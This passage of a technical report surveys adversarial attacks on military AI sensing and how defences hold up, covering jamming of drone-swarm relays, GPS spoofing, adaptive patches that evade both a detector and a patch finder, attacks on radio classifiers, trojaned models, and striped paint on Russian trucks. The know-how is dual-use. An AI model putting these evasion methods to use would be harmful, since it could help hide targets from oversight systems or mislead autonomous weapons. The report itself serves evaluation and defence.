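Drones in a swarm exchange positions and divide up tasks by radio. An attacker may do more damage by disrupting one well-chosen link than several others. Suppose six drones work in two groups of three, and a seventh relays messages between the groups. If one of the six loses its link, the other five and the relay can still reach one another. If the relay loses its link, each of the six can reach only the other two in its group, so 9 of the 15 pairs among them are cut off. Each group may then conclude that the other is lost and take over its tasks.

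*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) describes the loss of a relay as a way to split a swarm. It cites a study in which drones trained under simulated jamming completed 40% more missions than drones using traditional protocols. Swarms that coordinate without radio are immune to this kind of jamming but work together less efficiently. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) argues that the disruption of one link can spread until the whole network loses communication. The risk depends on how many alternative routes messages have.

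Blocking only particular messages could be harder to notice than blocking all of them. If the drones stop receiving position updates but still receive commands, they may keep flying based on each other's last known positions. A drone travelling at 15 metres a second would be 30 metres from the position it reported two seconds earlier. Drones that number their messages would detect the gap, and encryption can make it difficult for the attacker to tell which messages to block.

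False positions can also cause trouble without breaking any link. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that defences for single drones mostly ignore satellite positioning errors of up to 10 metres because they look like ordinary inaccuracy. That is usually safe for a drone flying alone. But if two drones keep 10 metres apart by comparing reported positions, a false offset of 8 metres in one position could leave the drones only 2 metres apart.

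The evidence on swarms is weaker than that on cars and consists mainly of arguments and simulations. No public field test appears to have measured the effect of jamming only selected links or messages in a flying swarm.

### A fatal crash without an attacker

Software can also mishandle conflicting sensor data when nobody is interfering with it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself and carried a laser scanner, radar and a camera. Zhang and colleagues at RAND analysed the crash using the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report.

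The car's software used an object's class and past positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever the class changed, the software erased those positions. It changed the woman's class at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and whenever it labelled her "other", it assumed she was standing still.

Six changes divide 5.6 seconds into seven periods averaging 0.8 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 1.1 metres in 0.8 seconds and almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. The software therefore kept discarding the evidence that would have shown her crossing the car's path. The car detected her but couldn't predict her movement in time to brake.

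Zhang and colleagues infer from the sequence of events that the software relied on whichever sensor reported a detection, rather than really fusing its sensors. A majority vote wouldn't have solved the problem, because two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. Voting works best when sensors make independent errors. If each of three sensors is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all fail on the same objects. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may be an unusual case for every sensor.

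Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, which the investigators said would have prevented the crash. A military tracker that discards those positions would be vulnerable to attacks that seem to have failed. A pattern that can't hide a truck could still make the truck's label switch between "truck", "building" and "other" often enough to stop the software from predicting where the truck is going.

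## Tests of defences for cameras, radio and combined sensors

A developer can train a model on attacked inputs, clean up an input before the model receives it, reject an input that looks wrong, or compare one sensor with another. Most of these defences work against the attack their designers tried. They also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking, such as missed vehicles, extra false detections or slower processing. A fair test therefore measures accuracy both on clean data and under attack, and includes an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs to get past the defence.

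### Why defences that looked strong have failed

A defence can make a model's weakness harder to find without removing it. The linear truck detector described earlier gives one picture a score of 0.6 and reports a truck if the score is above zero. If its owner rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before adding up the score, a very small change to a pixel usually disappears, so the gradient is zero and the gradient-sign method fails. But an attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient gets the original signs back. A change of 0.1 to each pixel survives the rounding and lowers the score by 1.0, as before.

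In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine newly published defences. Seven depended on hiding the gradient, and adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Some defences add a second model that looks for attacks. The attacker can include it in the calculation by making this total as small as possible:

L = L_obj + γ L_find

L_obj is the detector's highest object score, as before. L_find is the second model's confidence that the picture contains a patch, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. A pattern that has to fool both models may work less well on each, but the second model is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the first.

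An army's opponent can seldom do this calculation exactly, because it requires access to both the detector and the defence, but a captured drone may contain both. Adaptive attacks show how much protection would remain after a capture, while attacks transferred from another model show what an opponent without the drone might achieve.

### Training detectors to ignore patches

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. For each picture x with label y, the computer finds the change δ, within a set limit, that most increases the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the changed picture:

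minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

In the linear example, this favours a few strong clues over many faint ones. Suppose training leaves only 100 of the 1,000 weights, and those 100 pixels contribute 0.2 to the score. Changing each by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, so the detector still reports the truck. But if branches cover those pixels, the new detector loses the whole 0.2, while the old one would still get 0.4 from the other 900. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean data for reasons like this. *ARMOR* cites a detector that lost 36% of its mean average precision on clean pictures. It also reports that adversarial training on a small set of aerial pictures was unstable and performed poorly in every condition.

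ARMOR replaces the computed attack with patches of random pixels, which take less computation to make. The researchers first train a detector on ordinary pictures of the site where it will work. They then black out everything outside the labelled vehicles and put a random patch on each vehicle, so that the detector learns to rely on the vehicle and ignore the panel on its roof. A last round of training mixes the ordinary pictures back in. Without this round, the detector reported many false cars in the background, and average precision on clean pictures fell to 64%.

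The main test used pictures of the side street from the Australian field trial, 780 for training and 63 for testing. A second test used drone pictures of a car park. The table gives YOLOv3's average object score for the cars. Both detectors had ordinary training on the site (fine-tuning).

| Detector and site | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed on the detector being tested |
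|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR, street | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned only, car park | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ARMOR, car park | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The loss on clean pictures was small, and ARMOR's average stayed above the usual threshold of 0.5. The other defences in the street comparison scored between 0.31 and 0.48 against a patch computed on the original detector. ARMOR's lead may be larger than the adaptive results show, because the researchers computed an adaptive patch against ARMOR itself but reused one computed on the fine-tuned detector for the other defences.

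The result of an adaptive test also depends on how hard the testers try. When the researchers varied the attack's settings, one version lowered ARMOR's score on the street from 0.62 to 0.48. That version differed mainly in starting the pattern from random colours instead of an existing patch. Another team with more time might find a stronger attack.

With printed patches on car roofs, ARMOR scored 0.75 and the fine-tuned detector scored 0.38. The patches were generated from the original detector, so the outdoor test didn't include an adaptive attack. ARMOR had a larger drawback under motion blur. On blurred pictures without a patch, it scored 0.65, while the fine-tuned detector scored 0.95. On blurred pictures with a printed patch, ARMOR scored 0.59 and the fine-tuned detector scored 0.23. ARMOR could therefore be a poor choice for a fast drone that seldom encounters patches.

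### Finding the patch and covering it

Other defences do not change the detector. They search each picture for a patch, then smooth or cover it before detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine of these defences on pictures of people, using 11 detectors. The attacker had full access to each detector when computing the patches, but no access to the defence. Without a defence, average precision under attack was 31%.

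NutNet did best, raising average precision to 77%. It uses a model trained on ordinary pictures to remove the parts of a picture that don't fit, and takes 71 milliseconds per picture, or about 14 pictures a second. PAD, which looks for areas with unusual information content and compression quality, reached 76% but took about 30 seconds per picture, during which a drone's camera records 900 frames. The weakest method averaged 56%, and the lowest result for any method on a single detector was 6%.

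NutNet restored detection best, although it was only average at locating patches. A buyer should therefore judge a defence by how many people or vehicles the detector finds with it running, not by how accurately it outlines the patch. In tests with printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The benchmark also reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences. Defences that have complex or random components, or that rely on properties common to all patches, held up better.

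Results on people also carry over poorly to vehicles seen from above. PAD was close to the best defence in the benchmark, but in ARMOR's street test it was one of the methods that left cars below the threshold. In one picture, PAD found and covered only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the covered patch. This is probably because an overhead camera sees mostly the car's roof, so covering a patch there also hides much of the car, whereas a person's head and legs stay visible when the patch they are wearing is covered.

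Software that finds a patch can be useful just by reporting the patch's position, without repairing the picture. An army has little reason to put a patch on an empty field except as a decoy, so a patch probably marks something the army wants to hide.

### What a certificate for patches proves

A certified defence is evaluated by proof rather than by trying particular attacks. ObjectSeeker, one of two certified methods in the patch benchmark, runs a detector on many partly covered copies of a picture.

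Suppose a picture is 1,000 pixels wide and a truck fills columns 400 to 500. The software draws a vertical line every 10 pixels. For each line, it blacks out everything to the left in one copy and everything to the right in another, then runs the detector on both. It reports every truck the detector finds in any copy.

An attacker now puts a patch 20 pixels wide over columns 440 to 460. The copy with everything left of column 460 blacked out contains none of the patch but still shows 40 columns of the truck. The detector's output on that copy is therefore the same as it would be without a patch, and the owner can check it in advance on a clean picture. If the detector finds the truck from those 40 columns, no pattern in that position can hide the truck.

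The owner repeats the check for every position the patch could take. With lines every 10 pixels, at least 40 columns of the truck remain visible on one side or the other. If the detector passes every check, the truck has a certificate against any single patch of that width.

A patch 80 pixels wide in the middle of the truck leaves only 10 columns of it on either side, and few detectors would recognise a truck from those. Two patches, one at each end, also defeat the scheme as described, because any copy that covers both also covers the truck. *ARMOR* notes that ObjectSeeker fails against several patches or large ones. The proof applies only to missed trucks. If a pattern causes a false truck detection in one copy, the scheme still reports it, and covering parts of a scene may produce false detections even without an attacker.

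This example has 99 lines, and the detector must run 198 times per frame. It also works only if the truck fills many pixels. In the aerial pictures from New Zealand described earlier, a car was about 36 pixels long. A patch a fifth of that length would leave the detector only 14 pixels of car to recognise.

### Several image scales, spare models and scrambled pictures

Patches computed for one size often fail at another, so Zhang and colleagues at RAND proposed enlarging and shrinking each picture, running a separate model at each scale and combining the results. They argued that a patch is extremely unlikely to fool the models at every scale, and that disagreement between them would at least be a reason to call a person. If this took too much computing power, they recommended a single model that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible size, which would force the attacker to use enormous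 patches.

They reported no test of either idea. In the Jeep trial, slightly shrinking a picture removed a patch's effect, which supports them. But an attacker can account for several scales when calculating a patch, as was done for the patches used against ARMOR. Printed roof patterns greatly lowered YOLOv3's scores in the Australian trial, even though it searches at three scales within one network. Separate models should be harder to fool together, unless their training data makes them very similar.

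The number of false detections depends on the rule for combining the models. If the owner accepts a detection from any of three models, and each produces ten different false detections an hour, analysts may have 30 to check instead of ten. The team in the earlier example could check 50 detections an hour, so 30 false detections and 20 real vehicles would take all its time.

RAND's spare models are meant for an army that learns its model has been stolen. Once the army switches to a spare, an attacker who had full knowledge of the stolen model must attack an unknown one. In the test with small photographs, this would have raised accuracy under attack from 8% to at most 12%, still close to the 10% expected from guessing. Each spare was trained on only a third of the data. With far more data, a third might be enough to train a good model, but a single model trained on all of it would be even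 better.

Scrambling the pixels in a secret order protected the model better but reduced accuracy by 20%, because this kind of network recognises patterns among neighbouring pixels and scrambling separates them. The secret order also has to be stored on the drone, so an opponent who captures the drone might find both the order and the model.

### Training radio classifiers on attacked signals

Adversarial training works in the same way for radio. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard applied it to two modulation classifiers, using computer-generated signals with 24 modulations and a wide range of noise levels. The attacker had full access to the trained network, so the test was adaptive. The table gives accuracy against injected signals of different strengths.

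| Network and training | No attack | 0.3% of the signal's power | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet, adversarial | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| VT-CNN2, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2, adversarial | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |

The larger network, ResNet, gained 14.8 percentage points under the 1% attack and lost 24.7 on clean signals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the opponent attacks. If training costs c points on clean signals and gains g points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the attacked share of signals is above

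c / (c + g).

This is 24.7/39.5, or about 63%, for ResNet and 29% for VT-CNN2. An army that monitors mostly ordinary traffic would identify fewer signals overall with either adversarially trained network, though it might accept that if the attacked signals mattered most.

Training on stronger attacks didn't always help. ResNet did slightly worse at every attack strength in the table when trained against the 3% attack than when trained against the 1% attack. There are also some errors that no training can fix, because a 1% change can move the points of a 16-QAM or 64-QAM signal so far that the signal actually fits the other modulation.

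Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tried to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean signals by training several classifiers, each for one strength of attack. A separate network estimates the attack's strength and selects the matching classifier. It identified the correct strength out of four levels 72% of the time, and its mistakes were usually one level out. Accuracy rose from about 10% to 60% under the strongest attack and fell slightly on clean signals.

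That gain depended on training and testing with the same kind of attack, a one-step gradient attack. When the attacker instead searched for the smallest change that altered the label, the classifiers improved on the undefended network by only 8%. Retraining on the new attack raised accuracy to 57%. The paper describes the attacker as having perfect knowledge, but the attacker steals only the original classifier, without the defence. An attack computed on the whole two-step system would be a harder test, because it could also try to mislead the network that estimates the attack's strength.

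They also tested two defences from other teams. One passes signals through a network trained to remove noise. Its accuracy was near 50% under the weakest attack but fell to about 10% under stronger ones. The other averages the outputs of six classifiers, three of which work on the signal's frequencies. Its accuracy was almost 50% under the weakest attack, compared with more than 60% for the two-step defence.

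### Rejecting suspicious signals

In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021) passed the values from a network's last layer to a second classifier, which scores each modulation separately. If no score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the signal instead of labelling it. They also trained the network with added noise and softened labels, which set the target probability for the correct answer at 91% instead of 100%.

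The attacker knew the network, the second classifier and the threshold, and had to find a change that produced a wrong label with a score high enough for the system to accept. The table gives the share of attacked signals that the system either labelled correctly or rejected when the wanted signal was ten times as strong as the receiver's noise.

| Modulation | Injected power 1% of the signal's: no defence → defence | Injected power 10%: no defence → defence |
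|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 2% → 31% | 0% → 2% |
| 8-PSK | 1% → 54% | 0% → 6% |
| BPSK | 64% → 66% | 0% → 7% |
| 64-QAM | 13% → 59% | 0% → 34% |
| Single-sideband voice | 16% → 98% | 0% → 59% |

The defence forces the attacker to use more power, but it barely works for three common digital modulations once the attack reaches a tenth of the signal's power.

Counting a rejected signal as a success for the defence makes sense if the listener fears being deceived. Rejection defeats a military sender trying to pass as civilian, because an unknown signal may attract attention. But it leaves the signal's modulation unidentified, so a sender who only wants to keep that secret has succeeded.

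The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the clean signals it would have labelled correctly. In a city with 10,000 civilian transmissions an hour, that would be about 1,000 rejections an hour. If that hour's traffic also included ten disguised military signals and the system rejected five of them, about one in 200 rejected signals would be military. Analysts would need other information, such as location, to decide which rejected signals to examine.

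RAND's speech tests show a similar problem in detecting altered recordings. When the researchers plotted recordings by their main statistical differences, those with static, reduced volume or a lower sampling rate formed clearly separate groups. Recordings with the computed adversarial change were much harder to tell from unaltered speech.

### What random noise can certify

Randomised smoothing can certify that an injected signal below a certain strength will not change a radio classifier's output. The receiver makes many copies of the incoming signal, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small injected signal shifts every copy slightly, so it can change the labels of only a limited share of them.

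Suppose the noise added to each number has a typical size of σ, and the true share of noisy copies that get the leading label is at least p. Then no change smaller in total than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here R is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If p is 50%, R is zero. If p is 97.7%, R is 2σ.

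The listener has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, and a cautious estimate weakens the certificate. A recording of 128 samples contains 256 numbers, so the added noise has a total energy of about 256σ², while the largest change the certificate covers has an energy of only R². The table shows how much stronger the added noise has to be than the attack for 95% confidence, in the best case for the listener, where every copy gets the same label.

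| Noisy copies | Share p that the listener can rely on | Noise power needed, as a multiple of the attack's |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% | 217 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 72 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 34 |

To certify a label against an attack with a tenth of the signal's power, the listener would have to add noise more than three times as strong as the signal, even with 1,000 noisy copies. A classifier is unlikely to give all of those copies the same label. These certificates are sound, but they therefore cover only attacks much weaker than those that have fooled radio classifiers.

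Smoothing may still help without a useful certificate, but it suits small changes spread over the whole input. The certificate is not designed for patches, which change a small area by a large amount. In ARMOR's street test, smoothing was the only defence whose average precision was poor even against random patches, at 72%.

### Removing harmful samples and adapting to new channels

In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to find the samples that mislead a classifier. A sample's Shapley value is the average change in the correct label's score when the sample is added to those already added, across all possible orders.

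Suppose a signal has two samples, A and B. The correct label scores 0.10 with neither sample, 0.50 with A alone, 0.05 with B alone and 0.30 with both. Adding A raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.25 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.325. Adding B lowers the score by 0.05 if it comes first and by 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is −0.125. Removing B from the full signal raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50.

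In the full method, a network classifies each signal as clean or attacked, and labels about 97% of clean signals correctly. For attacked signals, the software removes the most harmful of the 128 sample positions and uses a classifier retrained on signals shortened in the same way. In simulations with fairly clear signals, this raised accuracy under the strongest versions of three gradient attacks by about 25%, 51% and 34%. Under a fourth attack, which searches for the smallest effective change, the method beat the other defences by more than 20%.

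The software needs the correct labels to calculate these values. Dong and colleagues obtain them by having the sender transmit some known signals, which are attacked in the same way as the real ones. This requires a cooperating sender. If the sender is an enemy trying to hide its modulation, the listener would have to get the labels some other way, perhaps from a captured radio.

Known signals also helped Owfi and colleagues, who dealt with attacks and changed radio channels together. They first trained a classifier on many different attacks so that it would adapt quickly to a new one. They then moved it to a second collection of signals with harder channel conditions, and trained it to extract features that look the same in both collections. With ten labelled signals for each of seven modulations, its error rate was 39%, compared with 64% for a classifier trained on clean signals and then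 fine-tuned on the same labelled signals. With no labelled signals, the error rates were 54% and 80%. Guessing would be wrong 86% of the time.

The researchers combined five attack methods with eleven substitute networks, which makes 55 pairs, and kept five pairs for the final test. Each method appears in eleven pairs, so the classifier had met all five methods in training and only the pairings were new. The attacker worked from substitute networks and didn't adapt to the defence. The best version of the defence adapted in under half a second with only five labelled signals per modulation, so an army that can obtain a few reliable labels could update a classifier during an operation.

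### Combining different sensors

Zhang and colleagues at RAND argued that attacks are currently limited to one kind of sensor, and that using several kinds together would probably defeat them. A printed patch doesn't change a radar echo or stop a radio from transmitting. This is a strong argument for using several kinds of sensor against patches, but the benefit depends on how the software combines them.

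Suppose a camera normally finds a truck 90% of the time, a radar 80% and a radio receiver 60%, and a patch cuts the camera's rate to 10%. Each sensor also falsely reports a truck at 5% of empty locations. If their errors are independent, three simple rules for combining the sensors' reports give these results.

| Sensors that must agree | Trucks found, no attack | Trucks found, camera attacked | Empty places reported |
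|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 93% | 14% |
| Any two | 88% | 52% | 0.7% |
| All three | 43% | 5% | 0.01% |

Requiring two sensors to detect a truck nearly eliminates false reports but allows an attack on the camera alone to hide almost half the trucks. Accepting a detection from any one sensor resists this attack, but it produces about 20 times as many false reports and would suit an attacker who wants the system to report trucks that aren't there.

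The weaker assumption is that the sensors fail independently. A truck parked under a radar-scattering net, with its engine and radio off, may escape all three sensors, and its crew needs to know nothing about any model. A decoy with a heater and a reflector can deceive both a camera and a radar. A computed attack can also fool more than one sensor. In 2021 Yulong Cao and other researchers computed shapes for roadside objects that both a camera and a laser scanner would miss. An object's shape affects both sensors, while paint mainly affects the camera. Ordinary failures can also coincide, as they did in the Uber crash.

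Zhang and colleagues recommended that fusion software keep a lasting record of each object and match new detections to it by position, whatever class the detector assigns. Suppose three detections one second apart are labelled "truck", "building" and "truck", at 0, 15 and 30 metres along a road. Software that keeps the positions can calculate a speed of 15 metres a second and infer that the "building" is a vehicle. A more advanced tracker keeps several explanations, such as one moving truck or three parked objects, until later detections rule some out. However, false objects also last longer, and the attacks on trackers described earlier rely on this.

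Cross-checks between position sensors can also detect smaller errors if the software averages several comparisons. In the earlier example, the satellite receiver and the camera normally differ by about 4.5 metres, so a check on single readings accepts a difference of up to 13 metres. Averaging 25 comparisons reduces the normal spread to 0.9 metres and the limit to 2.7. A spoofer who holds a false position 10 metres off would pass the single-reading checks but fail the averaged one. This works only if the camera's errors vary from frame to frame. A map that is 10 metres out would set off the same alarm, and the check wouldn't identify which sensor was wrong.

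### Protected satellite receivers and fallback modes

A receiver can reject interference before any software evaluates it. If the receiver has two antennas, a jammer's wave reaches one slightly later than the other. The receiver delays the first copy by the same amount and subtracts one copy from the other, which cancels the jammer but keeps most signals from other directions. An array of N antennas can generally cancel N − 1 jammers this way, so four antennas can cancel three. The array loses the signal from any satellite in nearly the same direction as a jammer, and it adds size, weight and cost to a small drone.

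An antenna array can also reveal spoofing, because a single spoofer's false signals all arrive from one direction, while genuine satellite signals arrive from many parts of the sky. Encrypting or authenticating the satellite signals makes them much harder to fake, but an attacker can still jam them, or record them and rebroadcast them with a delay.

If the checks fail, the drone can ignore the satellite receiver and navigate by inertial sensors until its position becomes too uncertain. With a constant acceleration error a, the position error after t seconds is ½at². If the mission can tolerate an error of 50 metres and a is 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone can fly this way for √(2 × 50/0.01), or 100 seconds. At 20 metres per second it would cover 2 km, which may be enough to leave a small jammed area but not to complete a long flight.

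Attackers can also exploit the fallback itself. If a drone lands whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can bring it down just by causing a disagreement, which is easier than steering it. Testers should therefore count how often an attack triggers the fallback, as well as how often it misleads the drone.

### Official test programmes

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, dealt with trojans, which are models with planted triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the programme shifted its emphasis from detecting trojans to removing their effects. It produced public benchmark datasets and better methods for both tasks, but the report calls for further research because the problem is so difficult. The report also recommends overlapping defences at every stage of the supply chain. An army that buys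 a pretrained radio or vision model therefore can't rely on one scan of the finished model to prove that it is clean.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its GARD programme in 2019 to develop theory, defences and ways of testing them. Its public products include Armory, which is a testing platform, and APRICOT, which is a collection of 1,011 photographs with 60 printed patches. The patch benchmark calls APRICOT insufficient for evaluating defences because it covers too few kinds of attack and doesn't sort the patches by the type of detector they target. Shared test tools are a real outcome, but producing them is not the same as producing a defence that works on a fielded system.

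DARPA's later SABER programme aims to fill part of that gap by setting up a standing team to attack AI-equipped ground and air systems under operational conditions. The team would use physical, electronic and cyber methods as well as computed ones. Its tests would include the camera, the fusion software and the operator, which most of the experiments above leave out.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for testing the safety, security and robustness of applications throughout their life cycle. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. A patch finder tested only on old patches, or a radio classifier tested only on the attack it was trained to resist, would not meet that standard.

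## Observation of armed forces: striped trucks, decoys and counter-AI training

Armies rarely publish tests of their deceptions, so outsiders have to judge them from photographs, interviews, doctrine and purchase requests. The dazzle paint that navies used in the First World War was also hard to evaluate, and researchers were still reassessing the evidence in 2025.

### Dazzle paint on ships

A submarine crew in 1917 had to aim a torpedo at where a ship would be when the torpedo arrived, so it needed the ship's speed and heading. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026, reposted from France 24) that crews estimated these from cues such as mast height and the angle of the bow. No paint could hide a ship in every light and weather, so Norman Wilkinson,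 the English artist who ran the British naval camouflage unit, proposed using extreme contrasts of colour and shape to mislead submarine crews about a ship's size and course.

According to Meese and Strong's *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* (2025), the British and the Americans, the two main users of the paint, disagreed about its results after the war. The British found no clear evidence that it had ever confused the enemy. The Americans pointed out that they had lost only 1% of their painted ships, but they didn't compare this with their losses of unpainted ones.

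Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the first measurements in 1919. Observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships on a belt that imitated the sea, and set a dial to the direction they thought each ship was heading. His 12 designs used false perspective, such as converging lines on the hull that made a ship seem to be turning away. He reported errors of up to about 60 degrees.

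Meese and Strong found that Blodgett had averaged the sizes of the errors but ignored their directions, so opposite errors added up instead of cancelling. He had also made arithmetic mistakes, and they could use only 248 of his 288 results. His comparison with plain grey and black ships was too poorly documented to trust, so they ran a new one with edited pictures of his models. They concluded that the dazzle paint had turned the apparent heading by only about 7 degrees. Observers also judged ships to be sailing more directly across their view than they were, which caused a larger error of 19 to 23 degrees with or without dazzle.

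Suppose a ship 120 metres long sails at 6 metres a second, at 45 degrees to a submarine's line of sight, and a torpedo takes a minute to reach it. If the ship's paint makes the submarine's crew think the heading is 7 degrees closer to broadside than it is, their aim is off by about 29 metres. The ship spans 85 metres from that angle, so a torpedo aimed at its middle still hits. If the crew instead makes an ordinary error of 21 degrees, which can happen with or without the paint, their aim is off by about 74 metres and the torpedo misses.

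The two errors can also work against each other. In a computer experiment, Lovell and colleagues (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, found that the ordinary error typically cancelled the benefit of the paint, although the paint had more effect on people with sailing experience. Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011), in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, showed that dazzle can also distort apparent speed. The effect was greatest at high speeds, so they thought it might matter for vehicles under fire from handheld weapons at short range.

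Wilkinson wanted to mislead people about a ship they could already see. Paint meant to defeat a detector has to stop software from recognising a truck at all, so the naval results are poor evidence of whether it works.

### Stripes and swirls on Russian trucks

Early in 2026, Ukrainian units began sending cheap fixed-wing attack drones against supply vehicles far behind the Russian front. An officer of the Ukrainian National Guard's First Corps Azov described the campaign to Altman (2026) in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. His unit modified the US-made Hornet and other drones, which normally reach 50 km, to fly up to 250 km. Vehicles on the deeper roads carry more cargo, and Russia has a much larger area to protect. Along 100 km of front, extending the zone from 50 km to 300 km deep increases its area from 5,000 to 30,000 square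 kilometres.

The officer said the software can recognise the type of target and guide the drone through the last part of its flight. It could complete the attack without a person, but his corps leaves the decision to the operator. NDTV reported that open-source analysts had located about 150 strikes on Russian supply vehicles since early May and had probably missed many more. Khomenko reported in *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* that footage published on 13 April showed a Hornet with automated targeting hitting military trucks. Russian units therefore had a reason to try to confuse such software several weeks before striped trucks appeared in public.

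Photographs of the painted Russian trucks spread on social media in late May. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identifies Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted in at least two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most outside surfaces, including wheels and tyres. It is unclear whether the white was applied over black paint, the standard dark green or some of each.

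The photographs don't show how many trucks have the paint, who ordered it or where the trucks drive. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be a later development of the stripes, but the pictures may not have appeared online in the order that crews painted the trucks.

The purpose of the stripes is also an inference, though a strong one. A Russian military blogger captioned one picture as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". The photographs also fit an attempt at disguise better than recognition marks, such as the stripes Allied crews painted on aircraft in 1944 so that their own gunners would recognise them. A recognition mark should look the same on every vehicle and would not need to cover the tyres.

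### Arguments over whether the paint can work

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the striped paint may work better than many people realise, because it makes the trucks look unlike the images that vision models were trained on. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, adds that these models often rely on very specific features, which stripes can cover or break up.

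Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that detection software learns on its own which colours, patterns and textures go with each label, and that forest-green paint and the letter Z would be obvious clues to a Russian truck. He also said that designers have to keep military detectors narrow so that one trained on military buses doesn't report school buses. A detector that responds only to familiar military vehicles is safer for civilians, but new paint can defeat it more easily.

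Several Russian bloggers doubted that the stripes would work. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) quotes one who thought they were unlikely to affect current software, and another who called them useless against a drone under manual control. The channel Two Majors wrote that the stripes would help only a KAMAZ driving in a herd of zebras. The channel had shown the camouflage to three commercial AI systems, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and reported that all three recognised both the truck and the attempt to disguise it.

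That test is weak evidence of how a Hornet would perform. The commercial systems are large, run in data centres, and were asked about a picture someone had already chosen. A drone's detector must be small enough to run on board and must search a stream of frames in which a truck may fill only a few pixels. The test does suggest that the stripes leave enough of a truck's shape visible for a capable model to recognise, so the paint may lose its effect as onboard computers improve.

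The most common objection is that a person confirms the target. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. People can easily recognise a striped truck, which is much more conspicuous than a green one. Newdick replies that the paint is presumably meant for the earlier stage, when software searches for vehicles to show the operator. If the operator is supervising several drones, as the Hornet's design reportedly allows, a truck that the software does not detect may escape notice.

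How much the stripes matter depends on how closely the operator watches the video. Suppose software reports 80% of ordinary trucks and 40% of striped ones, and the operator confirms every truck it reports. Suppose also that an operator with one drone spots 60% of the ordinary trucks the software misses and 95% of the striped trucks it misses. In total, 92% of ordinary trucks and 97% of striped ones are found. If an operator with several drones spots only 10% and 30% of the missed trucks, the totals fall to 82% and 58%.

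| | Ordinary trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| One drone per operator | 92% | 97% |
| Several drones per operator | 82% | 58% |

With these figures, the same paint makes a truck slightly easier to find in the first case and much harder in the second. Stripes would therefore become more useful as Ukraine gives each operator more drones, unless Ukraine's software also improves.

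Once the operator has chosen a truck, the paint probably stops helping. Software can track a selected part of the image without classifying it as a truck, and sharp edges are generally easier to track than plain green paint.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal cameras, because engines show up whatever the colour of the bodywork. Newdick makes a similar point, particularly about longer infrared wavelengths. Dark paint warms more in sunlight than white paint, so stripes might show faintly on a thermal image by day, but they would fade after dark. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, said that the outcome also depends on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the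 heat signature or is used with other thermal camouflage.

### Retraining and civilian look-alikes

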